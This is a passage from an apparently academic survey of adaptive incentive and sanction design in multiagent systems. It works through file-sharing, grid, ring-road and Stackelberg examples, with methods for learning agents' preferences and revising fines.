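An incentive can harm the system more than the action it encourages helps, so the incentivator tests each combination of action and incentive. Starting with the best action, it checks whether the system would be at least as well off with that action and its incentive as with the next-best action and no incentive. If not, it tries the next-best action, and if no action passes, it offers no incentive.

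This check can reject an incentive for a better action and approve it for a worse one. Suppose an immediate upload is worth 6 to the system, a delayed upload 3 and a refusal −2, and providing the incentive reduces the value of an action by 4. An immediate upload with the incentive is worth 2, less than the 3 for a delayed upload without it, so it fails. A delayed upload with the incentive is worth −1, more than the −2 for a refusal, so it passes. The incentivator therefore offers the incentive for a delayed upload, when the same incentive for an immediate one would have left the system 3 units better off. A better rule would compare each action with what the agent would do if nobody intervened, although the incentivator would have to predict that.

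The later paper *Persuading agents to act in the right way* (Centeno, Billhardt and Hermoso, 2013) gives designers more options by presenting two policies. One attaches a positive incentive to the best action only. The other attaches incentives to every action the agent could choose, to steer it towards a good one.

The mechanism can also work alongside norms. *Incentive mechanisms for regulating open multiagent systems based on organizations* (Centeno, 2012) proposes one version that keeps the norms and learns which sanctions work on each agent. A second version also learns which actions to promote, for cases where good norms are hard to write or where behaviour that the existing norms leave free needs guidance.

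### When incentives interact

In the 2010 version, each incentivator ignores what the other agents are doing, which could easily waste effort. If ten agents hold a block that one peer needs, ten incentivators might each reward an upload even though one copy is enough.

*Adaptive Regulation of Open MAS* (Centeno and Billhardt, 2011) separates the two learning problems. Each incentivator still learns its own agent's preferences alone, from that agent's immediate reactions, but the incentivators learn together which combination of actions to promote. They calculate a shared reward for the whole system using a gossip algorithm, in which each program repeatedly passes information to others so that it spreads without a central controller. In the example, a tenth copy of the block would add nothing to that reward, so the incentivators could learn not to offer incentives for it.

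When incentivators share a reward, it is harder to tell which of them caused an improvement. If fifty of them change their incentives at once and downloads speed up, any one of those changes may not have helped. The incentivators therefore need more trials to learn than a single agent would.

### Tests on a grid and in a file-sharing network

Centeno and colleagues first tested incentivators on the grid described earlier, where the system's goal is to keep 30 agents near the centre and the agents' goal is to reach the corners. The incentivators could recolour squares or change an agent's money by up to 5%. When the agents' preferences were random, both the system and the agents did better with incentivators than with the norm and its 50-unit fine. When every agent gave money a weight of only 0.1, the agents still did better with incentivators, but the system's utility was only slightly higher.

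That advantage is surprisingly small, given that the mechanism is meant for this situation. This may be partly because the fines it collected counted as a benefit to the system.

The file-sharing test is closer to a real application. Centeno and Billhardt simulated 50 peers sharing one file through a simplified version of BitTorrent, a protocol that splits a file into blocks. Each peer decided which neighbours to ask for its next block and which requests to answer. It paid a regular fee for its bandwidth and cared about the fee, the bandwidth, the number of blocks it exchanged and the time it spent. The system was meant to move as many blocks as possible, quickly and with little use of the network.

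For comparison, the researchers wrote three norms before knowing the population:

- A peer must not use more than 85% of its bandwidth.
- A peer must upload a block when at least 25% of its bandwidth is free.
- A peer must not request a block from more than 85% of its neighbours.

The simulation detected every violation and raised the violator's fee by 5 units. Incentivators could change both fees and bandwidths. The main test used peers that were sensitive to the fee, so raising it was a suitable sanction.

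| Regulation | Average utility of the peers | Utility of the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | Lowest |
| Norms | Below incentivators | Similar to incentivators |
| Incentivators | Second highest | Similar to norms, but slower to get there |
| Both | Similar to norms | Highest |

Of the 50 peers, 49 downloaded the whole file with norms alone, and 49 did so with incentivators alone, though they took longer because the incentivators had to learn. With both, all 50 finished, in only slightly more time than with norms alone. A difference of one peer is too small to mean much, but it is encouraging that incentivators roughly matched a well-chosen sanction without initially knowing the peers' preferences. Peers did better under incentivators than under norms because they could earn a lower fee, whereas the norms could only raise it.

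Centeno and Billhardt also ran tests with peers that were less sensitive to the fee, to represent a badly designed norm. They report that incentivators clearly outperformed the norms in these tests. Of their results, this one bears most directly on mis-specified sanctions, but the 2011 paper gives no figures for the size of the improvement.

Both comparisons also favour the incentivators for a reason unrelated to tailoring. The norms could take only money, while the incentivators could change money and something else. If peers don't mind a higher fee but do mind losing bandwidth, a designer could replace the fee increase with the same bandwidth cut for everybody. A fair test of tailoring would include that uniform cut as a third arrangement.

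Centeno and Billhardt also present the mechanism as a way to respond to changes in the population. Under the learning rule, the speed of that response would depend on α. Suppose an incentive has always worked, so its score is 1, and the agent suddenly stops caring about it. With α at 0.1, the agent has to refuse seven times before the score drops below that of an untried attribute, which is 0. With α at 0.5, two refusals are enough, but two accidental refusals would also make the incentivator abandon a good incentive. If a new agent replaces the old one, its incentivator may have to learn its preferences from scratch.

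All the agents in these tests were programs whose preferences had the form that the incentivators assumed. They chose whatever maximised their utility, and each attribute contributed to it separately. Real preferences often don't add up this way. For example, extra download speed is worth little to an agent with nothing to download, so an incentive that once worked could later fail. The mechanism also assumes that agents and the system mean the same thing by each attribute, and that the sets of attributes and actions are finite. The tests didn't include agents that deliberately mislead the incentivator.

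### What exploring costs

When an incentivator tries an incentive that fails, someone on the platform doesn't get a file. Suppose the incentivators have learned that speed works on the 60 agents that care little about points. With ε at 0.1 and two attributes, they still offer points for 5% of requests, and the agents refuse. If each agent receives one request, this causes 60 × 0.05 × 6 = 18 units of net harm, compared with 360 under the original 10-point penalty. Exploring therefore does little harm here, leaving aside the resources needed for the speed increases.

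Finding the right incentive by trial would take more attempts if there were ten attributes and only one mattered to the agent. An incentivator that tried the attributes in random order, always in a large enough amount, would get 4.5 refusals on average before finding the right one. An agent that left after ten requests would, on average, have refused almost half of them. The method therefore suits agents that stay for a long time.

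An incentivator could stop exploring once it found an incentive that worked, and resume if the agent began to refuse. That would save the 18 units, but it might miss a cheaper incentive. If violating a norm would be disastrous, even one failed experiment is unacceptable.

Incentivators would learn about newcomers faster if they could start from what other incentivators had already discovered, but they would have to share information about their agents.

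### A profile of every agent

In Centeno and Billhardt's approach, an incentivator handles every action its agent takes and builds a profile of what the agent wants and what it would hate to lose. They call the approach non-intrusive because the incentivator observes behaviour without asking questions. That description is easy to dispute, because an agent that could decline to answer a questionnaire has no way to use the system without revealing how it reacts to incentives. If the agent works for a person, the profile may also reveal things about that person, such as that they are short of money.

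The institution could misuse this information. In the grid simulation, the system's goal was to make money for itself, and an institution with that goal could use the profiles to charge each agent the most it would pay. The incentivator's check on proposed incentives would not prevent this, because it tests only whether the system benefits.

*MEDIATE* (2025) describes a more private mechanism, in which agents keep their local information to themselves. Each agent derives an incentive, which the paper calls a token, from its own estimates of value, and the agents then agree on one token for the whole group. This improved cooperation in simulated social dilemmas. But a single token brings back the problem of agents valuing the same thing differently, and in an open system, agents from many developers would have to be persuaded to follow the procedure.

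### Different consequences for the same act

Two agents that refuse the same request may face different consequences under this mechanism, which seems to violate the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The mechanism can also reward reluctance by giving faster downloads to an agent that holds out and little to one that uploads without much encouragement.

Defenders of tailoring can reply that a uniform sanction already treats agents unequally. The platform's 10-point penalty is ten times as heavy for an agent that values a point at 1 as for one that values it at 0.1, and the agent it burdens more is usually the one that was easier to deter.

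Tailoring penalties can greatly reduce what the agents that mind losing points lose to mistaken sanctions. In the earlier example, a uniform 90-point penalty made all 100 agents upload, but mistaken sanctions destroyed 207 units. If the platform instead set a penalty of 10 points for the 40 agents that mind losing points and 90 for the other 60, everyone would still upload. Mistaken sanctions would then destroy 47 units, with 40 × 0.05 × 10 = 20 in the first group and 60 × 0.05 × 9 = 27 in the second, where a 90-point penalty takes only 9 units from each agent.

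The reply supports making the burden equal, but an incentivator looks for whatever changes behaviour, which may not be an equal burden. The table compares three agents under the platform's original detection rates, where refusing raises the chance of a sanction by 0.45.

| Agent | Value of a point | Gain from refusing | Burden of a uniform 10 points | Points for a burden of 10 | Points needed to deter |
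|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 100 | 89 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

For A and B, the penalties that would burden them equally are similar to the penalties that would deter them. C values points as A does but gains more by refusing, so deterring C takes twice the burden for the same act. If C gains more because it needs its bandwidth more urgently, the heavier penalty punishes it for its need. The fact that uniform sanctions burden agents unequally does not justify penalizing C more heavily for that reason.

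It also doesn't justify differences that arise by chance. An incentivator records a reward of +1 whenever the agent complies, whether the incentive was barely sufficient or five times larger than necessary. Two identical agents could therefore face very different consequences because their incentivators happened to try different values first. A reward that also counted the burden on the agent would favour milder incentives and reduce these differences.

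Fines scaled to income also treat people differently for the same offence, but drivers can look up the formula and challenge a mistake about their income. An agent can find out from its incentivator what will happen if it refuses, but this does not explain why its penalty is heavier than its neighbour's or let it appeal.

The platform may not need individual penalties. A uniform bandwidth cut that every agent valued at 10 would destroy 50 units through mistakes, slightly more than the 47 under tailored point penalties. The designer could use incentivators for a limited period to discover that all the agents mind losing bandwidth, then delete the profiles and apply the same cut to everyone. Individual tailoring is easier to justify when no single sanction matters to all the agents.

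## Inferring preferences from responses to incentives, and the limits of doing so

An incentivator can find out that extra download speed makes its agent upload, but it learns little from this about how the agent would respond to an incentive it has not tried. A designer with a model of how the agent decides can learn more from the same observations, because each response rules out some of the preferences the agent might have.

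### Policy teaching

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider someone who can reward an agent but cannot give it orders, such as a website owner who wants users to contribute content. They call this problem policy teaching. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

A Markov decision process describes the agent's situation. It has a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. The agent chooses the policy with the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The designer can observe the agent's policy and knows everything about the process except the rewards.

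Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. A theorem by Ng and Russell (2000) identifies the reward functions that could explain an agent's policy, assuming the policy is optimal. In every state, following the policy must do at least as well as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. Each such comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the possible reward functions are those that satisfy all the inequalities.

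The region is usually large, so Zhang and Parkes shrink it by changing the incentives:

1. The designer guesses a reward function from the region.
2. The designer offers payments that would make the desired policy the agent's best one, by a clear margin, if the guess were right.
3. If the agent adopts the desired policy, the designer stops.
4. If the agent does anything else, the guess was wrong. The agent's new policy gives further inequalities, and the designer discards every reward function that violates them.

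Suppose an agent on the file-sharing platform has a request waiting. It can upload the file, which is worth u because the other agent will be more helpful later, or it can keep its bandwidth for a round, which is worth b, and then face the same choice again. With γ = 0.5, keeping the bandwidth in every round is worth b + b/2 + b/4 + … = 2b. A reward of r therefore makes the agent upload if u + r > 2b. The designer knows only that u and b are each between 0 and 10.

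Without a reward the agent never uploads, so 2b is at least u, which rules out a quarter of the possible pairs. The designer guesses the average of the remaining pairs, about u = 4.4 and b = 6.1. If that were right, any reward above 7.8 would work, so the designer offers 8. The agent still doesn't upload, so 2b − u is at least 8, which rules out just over half of the remaining pairs. The average of those left is about u = 3.8 and b = 8.0, which would require a reward of about 12.1. The designer offers 12.5, and the agent uploads.

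If the true values were u = 3 and b = 7, any reward above 11 would have been enough. The designer has learned that 2b − u is between 8 and 12.5, but still does not know u or b individually and does not need to know them to set the reward.

Zhang and Parkes show that when each guess is the average of the remaining region, every failed offer rules out at least 1/e of that region, or about 37%. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the number of states and the logarithm of the range of possible rewards. This upper bound is loose, at about 260 rounds for 16 states, rewards of at most 4, a discount factor of 0.7 and a margin of 0.01. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, a simpler way of choosing guesses needed about 10 rounds.

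The problem becomes harder if the designer wants the best behaviour it can induce with a limited budget, instead of one particular policy. In a second paper from 2008, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes prove that this version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In simulations of parents rewarding a child for walking home from school instead of staying in the park, their best method found the right rewards in fewer than 7 rounds on average, but the calculations took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20.

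A designer who stops at the first success may overpay for a long time. In the example, the designer pays 12.5 when slightly more than 11 would do. Offering 11.5 next time could save 1 unit on every later request, but the agent might refuse. Reddi and Brunskill's *Incentive Decision Processes* shows how to weigh the saving against the risk of refusal when the agent can only accept or reject an offer. The agent's answers always leave a single range of amounts it might need. With 20 possible reward levels there are at most 210 such ranges, so a computer can work out the best offer for each.

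### Adaptive incentive design

Policy teaching deals with one agent at a time. Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, consider several agents whose choices affect each other, and who choose amounts, such as how much bandwidth to share, instead of simply complying or not. They write each agent's cost as

f(x) = θ₁ × φ₁(x) + θ₂ × φ₂(x) + … + θₘ × φₘ(x)

Here x is the list of all the agents' choices and the φs are functions the planner knows. The θs are weights that represent the agent's preferences, and the planner has to estimate them. The planner adds an incentive to this cost. The incentive is also a weighted sum of known functions, but the planner sets its weights.

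Ratliff and Fiez allow for agents that play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. They also allow for myopic agents, which adjust their choices by a simple rule based on what has happened so far.

At an equilibrium, a slight change in an agent's choice makes no difference to its total cost, so the slope of the incentive cancels the slope of the agent's own cost. Since the planner knows the slope of the incentive, each observed choice gives an equation for the θs. The planner uses the error in its last prediction to update its estimate, sets the incentive that would produce the desired choices if the new estimate were right, and repeats.

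Suppose an agent has a cost of ½θx² for sharing x units of bandwidth and receives a reward of α per unit, so it shares x = α/θ. The planner wants it to share 5 units. The true θ is 2, but the planner's initial estimate is 1. After each round, the planner adds 0.04 × x × (α − estimate × x) to its estimate.

| Round | Estimate of θ | Reward per unit | Units shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
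| 2 | 1.25 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Ratliff and Fiez prove that the estimates converge to the true values exponentially fast, in the absence of noise, under three conditions:

- *Stability*: the slopes of the φs at the observed choices stay within some limit. Call the limit on their squared size c.
- *A small enough step*: the step size η satisfies η − ½η²c > 0, so it must be below 2/c. In the example c is 25 and the limit is 0.08. With a step of 0.1, the estimate would keep swinging above and below 2.
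- *Persistent excitation*: the agents' choices keep providing information about every one of the θs.

The planner's incentive functions must also be flexible enough to make the desired choices an equilibrium, whatever the θs are. Even then, the agents may settle on a different equilibrium. With noisy observations, the step size has to shrink over time and the guarantee is weaker, with the average squared prediction error falling only to the variance of the noise.

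Persistent excitation is the hardest condition to meet. In control theory it usually requires enough variation over a run of rounds, but Ratliff and Fiez state it for each round, and one observed number can satisfy that only if there is one unknown weight. Only the proof that the planner recovers the agents' preferences uses this condition. The planner's predictions can become accurate without it, so a planner could steer agents successfully while being wrong about what they want.

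This seems to have happened in one of their simulations, in which two players chose angles. The planner's estimate of one player's preferences apparently never reached the true value. Discouraging large incentives fixed the estimate but also created a second stable equilibrium that the planner did not want. In another simulation, two competing firms moved to the target prices almost at once, but the estimates of their preferences took much longer to converge, since agents that already behave as the planner wants reveal little more about their preferences.

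Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Minimized Regret*, call the condition restrictive and hard to check in advance. They prove that random incentives provide enough variation when costs are quadratic, as in the table's example. Their planner switches between random incentives to learn and targeted ones to steer, and the average squared distance from the target falls to zero over time. On the platform, agents would sometimes face arbitrary rewards or penalties purely for measurement.

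### Improving incentives without learning the rewards

Ma, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, return to a single agent that makes a sequence of decisions, but they skip the step of estimating its rewards. A leader chooses payments x for the follower's actions to maximise

J(x) = V(π(x)) − h(x)

where π(x) is the follower's best policy given its own rewards plus the payments, V is the leader's benefit from that policy and h is the cost of paying. The problem has two levels because the leader has to optimise over the results of the follower's own optimisation.

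Ma and colleagues assume that the follower chooses better actions more often, but does not always choose the best one. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the follower and the temperature τ measures how random its choices are. Small changes in the payments then cause small changes in the follower's policy. If the follower always chose its best action, its policy could change suddenly, leaving the leader no gradient to follow.

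The leader can use the chain rule to calculate the slope of J from the effect of Q on the leader's benefit and the effect of a payment on Q. The second effect equals the expected discounted number of times the follower will take the action that earns the payment. Given τ, the leader can estimate both effects from the follower's observed behaviour. It uses a separate sample for each so that their errors are independent, then adjusts the payments in the direction estimated to increase J and observes again.

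Ma and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where J is flat, although halving their bound on the squared slope takes four times as many rounds. That point may not be the best one. In an example from the paper, a follower with τ = 0.1 chooses between two destinations, with a reward of 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The leader gains 1 if the follower goes to the first, and can pay the follower x to go there. The best payment is zero, because persuading the follower costs the leader more than it gains. But a leader that started with a payment of 1 would raise it to about 1.21, where the follower chooses the first destination 89% of the time and J is about −0.32.

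The method was also tested on a small network in which the follower earned 1 for reaching one state and the leader earned 1 if the follower reached another. Without payments, the leader's expected benefit was 0.15. When each unit of payment cost the leader between 0.1 and 0.3, the best payment was about 1.33, which raised the benefit to about 0.65. At a cost of 0.5, the leader did best to pay nothing.

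A leader that didn't know the follower's rewards reached almost the same result within 200 rounds. The payoff fluctuated when the leader observed only 20 of the follower's journeys per round, and was steadier with 100 or 200. Results were similar for a simulated robot on a six-by-six grid. These results are encouraging, but even 20 journeys per round adds up to 4,000 over 200 rounds, and the leader in the small network set only one payment.

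### The worth of the incentive

All of these methods assume that the designer knows what the incentive is worth to the agent, though they do not require the designer to know the agent's own rewards or costs. A sanction is mis-specified when the designer is wrong about what it is worth to the agent. Zhang and Parkes add payments directly to the agent's rewards, and Ratliff and Fiez add incentives directly to its costs. Ma and colleagues allow a payment to have a more complicated effect, provided the leader knows how the follower's reward changes with it.

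Policy teaching works fairly well despite the mistake. An agent that cares little about the reward looks like one with more to gain from disobeying, so the designer can still find a large enough reward if the range of guesses extends that far. If the agent places no value on the reward, the designer eventually runs out of guesses. In the example, 2b − u cannot exceed 20, so an agent that turned down a reward of 21 would show that either the range of guesses or the kind of reward was wrong.

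The method of Ma and colleagues is more vulnerable, because the leader calculates the effect of a payment from a formula and never checks whether the last change in payment altered the follower's behaviour. Suppose the follower in the two-destination example goes to each destination half of the time and ignores the payment. The formula still gives a slope of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 − 1 = 1.5, so the leader keeps raising the payment. Each increase lowers the leader's payoff, but the published stopping rule ends the process only when the payoff stops changing. A designer using this method should add a test of whether payments change the follower's behaviour at all.

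### Different preferences behind the same behaviour

The upper-bound test can show that the assumed preferences are wrong, but many other preferences may fit the behaviour equally well. A reward of zero in every state satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities, because an agent that cares about nothing could behave in any way. Observing the same behaviour again under the same sanctions does not remove this ambiguity.

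Randomness in the agent's choices helps, because how often it takes each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another. Ma and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues (2023) for followers like theirs. If the leader knows the temperature, the policy determines the rewards except for changes of the form

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

Here φ assigns a number to each state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The agent receives extra reward when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves. This changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same.

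Ma and colleagues prove that this remaining ambiguity does not affect which payments are best. Two followers whose rewards differ only in this way still behave alike when the same payments are added to their rewards, so the best payments for one are also the best for the other.

The result does not extend to sanctions that change what happens next. Suppose one agent saves 4 units by refusing an upload. Another saves 13 but must spend 10 in the following round answering the requester's complaint. With γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4 to the second agent too, so both respond identically to every fine. Now suppose the platform fines each refusal 5 and immediately suspends the agent, and neither agent has further use for the platform. The first agent would lose 1 by refusing, so it uploads. Suspension spares the second agent the complaint, so it gains 13 − 5 = 8 by refusing. A designer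 who had tested only fines could not have predicted that the two agents would respond differently.

A wrong model of how agents decide can also fit their behaviour well. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), analyse how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred rewards become wrong. For example, an agent might value a point at 1 and gain 4 by refusing. If it believes that refusing raises its chance of a sanction by 0.2, it will refuse until the penalty exceeds 20 points. If the true increase is 0.45, a designer who assumes that the agent knows this will conclude that it values a point at 4 / (0.45 × 20) = 0.44.

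That estimate correctly predicts the agent's response to any number of points, as long as nothing else changes. But suppose the platform starts inspecting every request and announces that refusing now raises the chance of a sanction by 0.9. The designer calculates that the agent needs a penalty of 10 points, but about 4.4 would be enough if the agent believes the announcement.

A designer should therefore test an estimate of agents' preferences on the kind of change it will be used to predict. If the estimate correctly predicts how agents respond to larger fines, that is good evidence that it will hold for still larger fines, but weak evidence that it will hold for suspensions or a new inspection system.

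### Agents that feign preferences

Zhang and Parkes assume that the agent responds to each offer without considering how its response will affect later offers. An agent that thinks ahead can exploit this. In the file-sharing example, an agent with u = 3 and b = 4 would gain 11 by accepting the first offer of 8. If it knew that the next offer would be 12.5, it could keep its bandwidth for one round and then upload, for a total of 4 + 0.5 × (3 + 12.5) = 11.75. The designer would wrongly conclude that 2b − u was at least 8, when it is 5.

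An agent can also pretend not to mind a sanction. Under the platform's original 10-point penalty, an agent that values a point at 1 loses only 0.5 on average by refusing instead of uploading, because the penalty is only just large enough to deter refusal. Suppose the agent refuses ten times, losing 5 in total, and the designer decides that points were the wrong thing to take and cuts bandwidth instead. If the agent doesn't mind losing bandwidth, it now gains 4 from every refusal and is better off overall after two more requests.

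*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this behaviour in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In its example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The ranger considers the poacher equally likely to be type A or type B. The table shows the payoffs.

| Patrolled area | Attacked area | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
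|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger knows that the poacher is type A, it should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. Gan and colleagues assume that the indifferent poacher attacks area 1, which gives the ranger 1/2. If the ranger knows that the poacher is type B, it should patrol each area half of the time, and both players get 0.

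A ranger who tries to learn the poacher's type from its behaviour gives type A a reason to act like type B. If type A does so, the ranger patrols the areas equally, and type A's average payoff from attacking area 1 is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 instead of 0. The ranger's payoff against type A falls from ½ to 0.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against an apparent type B. A real type B then prefers to attack area 2, and the ranger loses only 0.005. To keep up the pretence, type A would also have to attack area 2, for an average payoff of ½ × 1/3 − ½ × 1 = −1/3, so it does better to be honest. The ranger's average payoff across both types rises from 0 to almost 0.25.

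This remedy depends on knowing the possible types and how likely each one is. Gan and colleagues prove that, even with that knowledge, finding a strategy close to the best one is computationally hard in general. They also point out that the follower's deception can benefit the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that pretends to like mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate, which leaves both better off.

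Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower feign any preferences, not just those on a fixed list of types. They show that the follower can efficiently compute which preferences are best to feign, and that feigning them can increase its payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. If the leader learns only from the follower's responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the payoff the leader could guarantee without knowing anything about the follower. For the ranger, that guaranteed payoff is about −0.0025. Learning may therefore gain the leader nothing against a follower that can do this.

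How much this matters depends on the agents. Reddi and Brunskill defend assuming that agents are short-sighted in cases such as people who do not know their own preferences about exercise. The assumption is less convincing for software whose operator profits from misleading the platform. Zhang and Parkes mention in a footnote that a simple rule can still teach a strategic agent the desired policy if the agent is patient enough and the available incentives are sufficient. That would produce the desired behaviour but would not reveal the agent's true preferences.

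### Rules that need less knowledge of preferences

Another response is to look for rules that work even if the designer hasn't learned what each agent values. In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes. As Ratliff and Fiez explain, the classical approach assumes that the designer starts with a probability distribution over the agents' preferences and chooses a mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, ask what a designer can achieve without relying on assumptions about what agents believe about one another. They find that in many settings, honesty has to be each agent's best choice whatever the other agents' preferences are, provided the others are honest too.

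An auction can meet this requirement on the platform. Suppose three agents hold a requested file, and uploading it would cost them 3, 4 and 9. Each states the lowest payment it would accept. The platform gives the job to the agent with the lowest figure and pays it the second-lowest. If all three are honest, the first agent uploads the file and receives 4. It would still have received 4 if it had asked for 3.50, and asking for 5 would have lost it the job and a profit of 1. The platform doesn't need to know any agent's costs in advance, and no agent gains by misstating its own.

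To get this robustness, the designer gives up the advantage of knowing the agents' costs. A platform that knew the first agent's cost could have paid it 3 instead of 4. If the second agent had been offline, the platform would have paid 9. When only one agent holds the file, there is no second figure to set the payment, so the platform needs another rule.

A robust penalty is wasteful for a similar reason. To be sure of deterring agents that may value a point at anything from 0.1 to 1, the platform has to use the 90-point penalty, which destroys far more value through mistakes than tailored penalties do. Even that penalty won't deter agents that don't value points at all.

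The auction has the same weakness, because it works only for agents that value the payment. An agent with no use for the platform's money would not upload a file for any amount.

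## Revising sanctions while the system runs

A designer who discovers that a sanction is wrong usually has to correct it while agents keep using the system. Dell'Anna and colleagues built a program, which they call a supervisor, that revises the fines on their simulated ring road while the cars keep driving.

### The control loop

The supervisor can set different sanctions in different contexts, such as a quiet road with an obstacle or a busy road without one. A complete list of sanctions, with one for every norm in every context, is a *configuration*. The supervisor starts with some configuration and repeats five steps:

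1. It enforces the current sanctions and records which norms the cars break and whether the system meets its objectives.
2. It updates the Norm Bayesian Network with these records and estimates the probability of meeting the objectives. If this reaches a threshold that the designer has chosen, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it finds the context in which the system is most likely to miss its objectives.
4. For each norm, it decides whether cars in that context should break it more often or less often.
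5. It searches for sanctions that should produce this change, and enforces them.

This is a variant of hill climbing, a search method that moves from one solution to a better one nearby. Ordinary hill climbing stops when no neighbouring solution is better, even if a much better one exists further away. The supervisor keeps going until it reaches the threshold or has tried every configuration. If no configuration reaches the threshold, it settles on the best one it has found.

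The supervisor works on one context at a time, so it does not change sanctions that are already effective. If jobs on the file-sharing platform were often late at busy times but rarely at quiet times, a similar program would change only the busy-time penalty.

### Deciding which violations to reduce

Dell'Anna and colleagues propose six strategies for the fourth step. An invented example shows how they differ. In one context, the council has a 50% chance of meeting its objectives when cars obey both the speed limit and the minimum gap, 90% when they break exactly one norm, and 10% when they break both. Perhaps slow cars with long gaps hold up traffic, while fast cars with short gaps keep having to brake. Cars currently break each norm half the time, independently of the other, so the overall chance is (50 + 90 + 90 + 10) / 4 = 60%, but the council wants 70%.

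*Synergy-based* strategies choose only a direction for each norm. Naive synergy evaluates each norm separately. The chance of success averages (50 + 90) / 2 = 70% when cars obey the speed limit and (90 + 10) / 2 = 50% when they speed, so the strategy recommends less speeding. The calculation is the same for the gap, so it recommends fewer violations there too. But if the council stopped all violations of both norms, its chance of success would fall to 50%.

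Combined synergy avoids this mistake by comparing combinations of obeying and violating the norms. Its best combination is to break exactly one norm, so the recommendation is fewer violations of one and more of the other.

*Sensitivity-based* strategies also estimate how large each change should be. Naive sensitivity analysis again considers one norm at a time. It looks for a change Δ in the violation rate that satisfies

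P(objectives met) + slope × Δ ≥ threshold

where the slope is the chance of success when cars violate the norm minus the chance when they obey it. For speeding, the slope is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The council needs 0.6 − 0.2 × Δ ≥ 0.7, so Δ must be −0.5 or lower, which means that speeding has to fall from 50% to zero. This is correct if nothing else changes. But the strategy makes the same calculation for the gap and then changes both, which again gives a 50% chance of success.

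The strategy called n-CPT sensitivity analysis solves for all the changes together. (CPT stands for conditional probability table, the part of the network that stores these chances.) With x as the change in speeding and y as the change in gap violations, the condition becomes

0.6 − 0.2x − 0.2y − 1.2xy ≥ 0.7

The last term represents the interaction between the norms. Its coefficient is the chance of success when cars break both norms, plus the chance when they obey both, minus the two chances when they break only one: 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.2. Setting x and y both to −0.5 gives 0.5, which is too low. Setting x to −0.5 and y to 0 gives 0.7, so one solution is to stop the speeding and leave the gap alone.

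*Category-based* strategies also consider what the cars were probably doing when the system failed. Here, they were most likely breaking both norms. Synergy+MLE (for "most likely explanation") recommends fewer violations of a norm if obeying it helps and cars were probably breaking it when the system failed. It recommends more violations of any norm that helps when cars break it. The state-based strategy also considers whether average obedience is above a threshold, and then revises only some of the norms. If obedience is already high, for example, it looks for a norm that harms the system when cars obey it, rather than trying to raise obedience further.

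### Finding sanctions that should produce the change

The supervisor can't order cars to speed less, so it uses the upper bounds on violations to turn each recommendation into a fine. Suppose half the cars in the uniform population speed at a sanction of 1. Raising the sanction to 2 would lower the bound to 25%, so it should cut speeding by at least 25 percentage points. Raising it to 3 should cut speeding by 50 points. The supervisor needs a cut of 50 points, so it chooses 3.

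When there are several norms, the revision mechanism checks untried sets of sanctions, starting with those closest to the current set, and takes the first that fits the recommendations. For the sensitivity strategies, it also accepts a set that satisfies at least 80% of the recommendations. If it finds none, it picks an untried set at random.

The search needs shortcuts because the number of possible sanction sets grows quickly with the number of norms. With four possible sanctions for each norm, two norms have 16 sets per context, but ten norms have more than a million. One shortcut is to change all the sanctions revised in each step by the same amount. From sanctions of 1 and 1, the search can move directly to 2 and 2 or to 3 and 1, but not to 3 and 2.

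Another shortcut is to consider only equal or heavier sanctions for a norm that cars should break less often. This is safe when preferences are consistent, because a heavier sanction is then guaranteed never to raise the bound for any norm. Without that guarantee, a heavier fine for driving too close could increase speeding. The best way to reduce violations of both norms might then be to raise the speeding fine and *lower* the fine for driving too close, but a supervisor using this shortcut would never consider that combination. Dell'Anna and colleagues say that designers can still use the search when preferences are inconsistent, but without the guarantee.

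When the supervisor wants more violations, it considers both raising and lowering the sanction. If heavy traffic keeps speeding at 20% under a sanction of 1, the bound of 25% at a sanction of 2 seems to leave room for more speeding, so the supervisor could, oddly, raise the fine to try to increase it.

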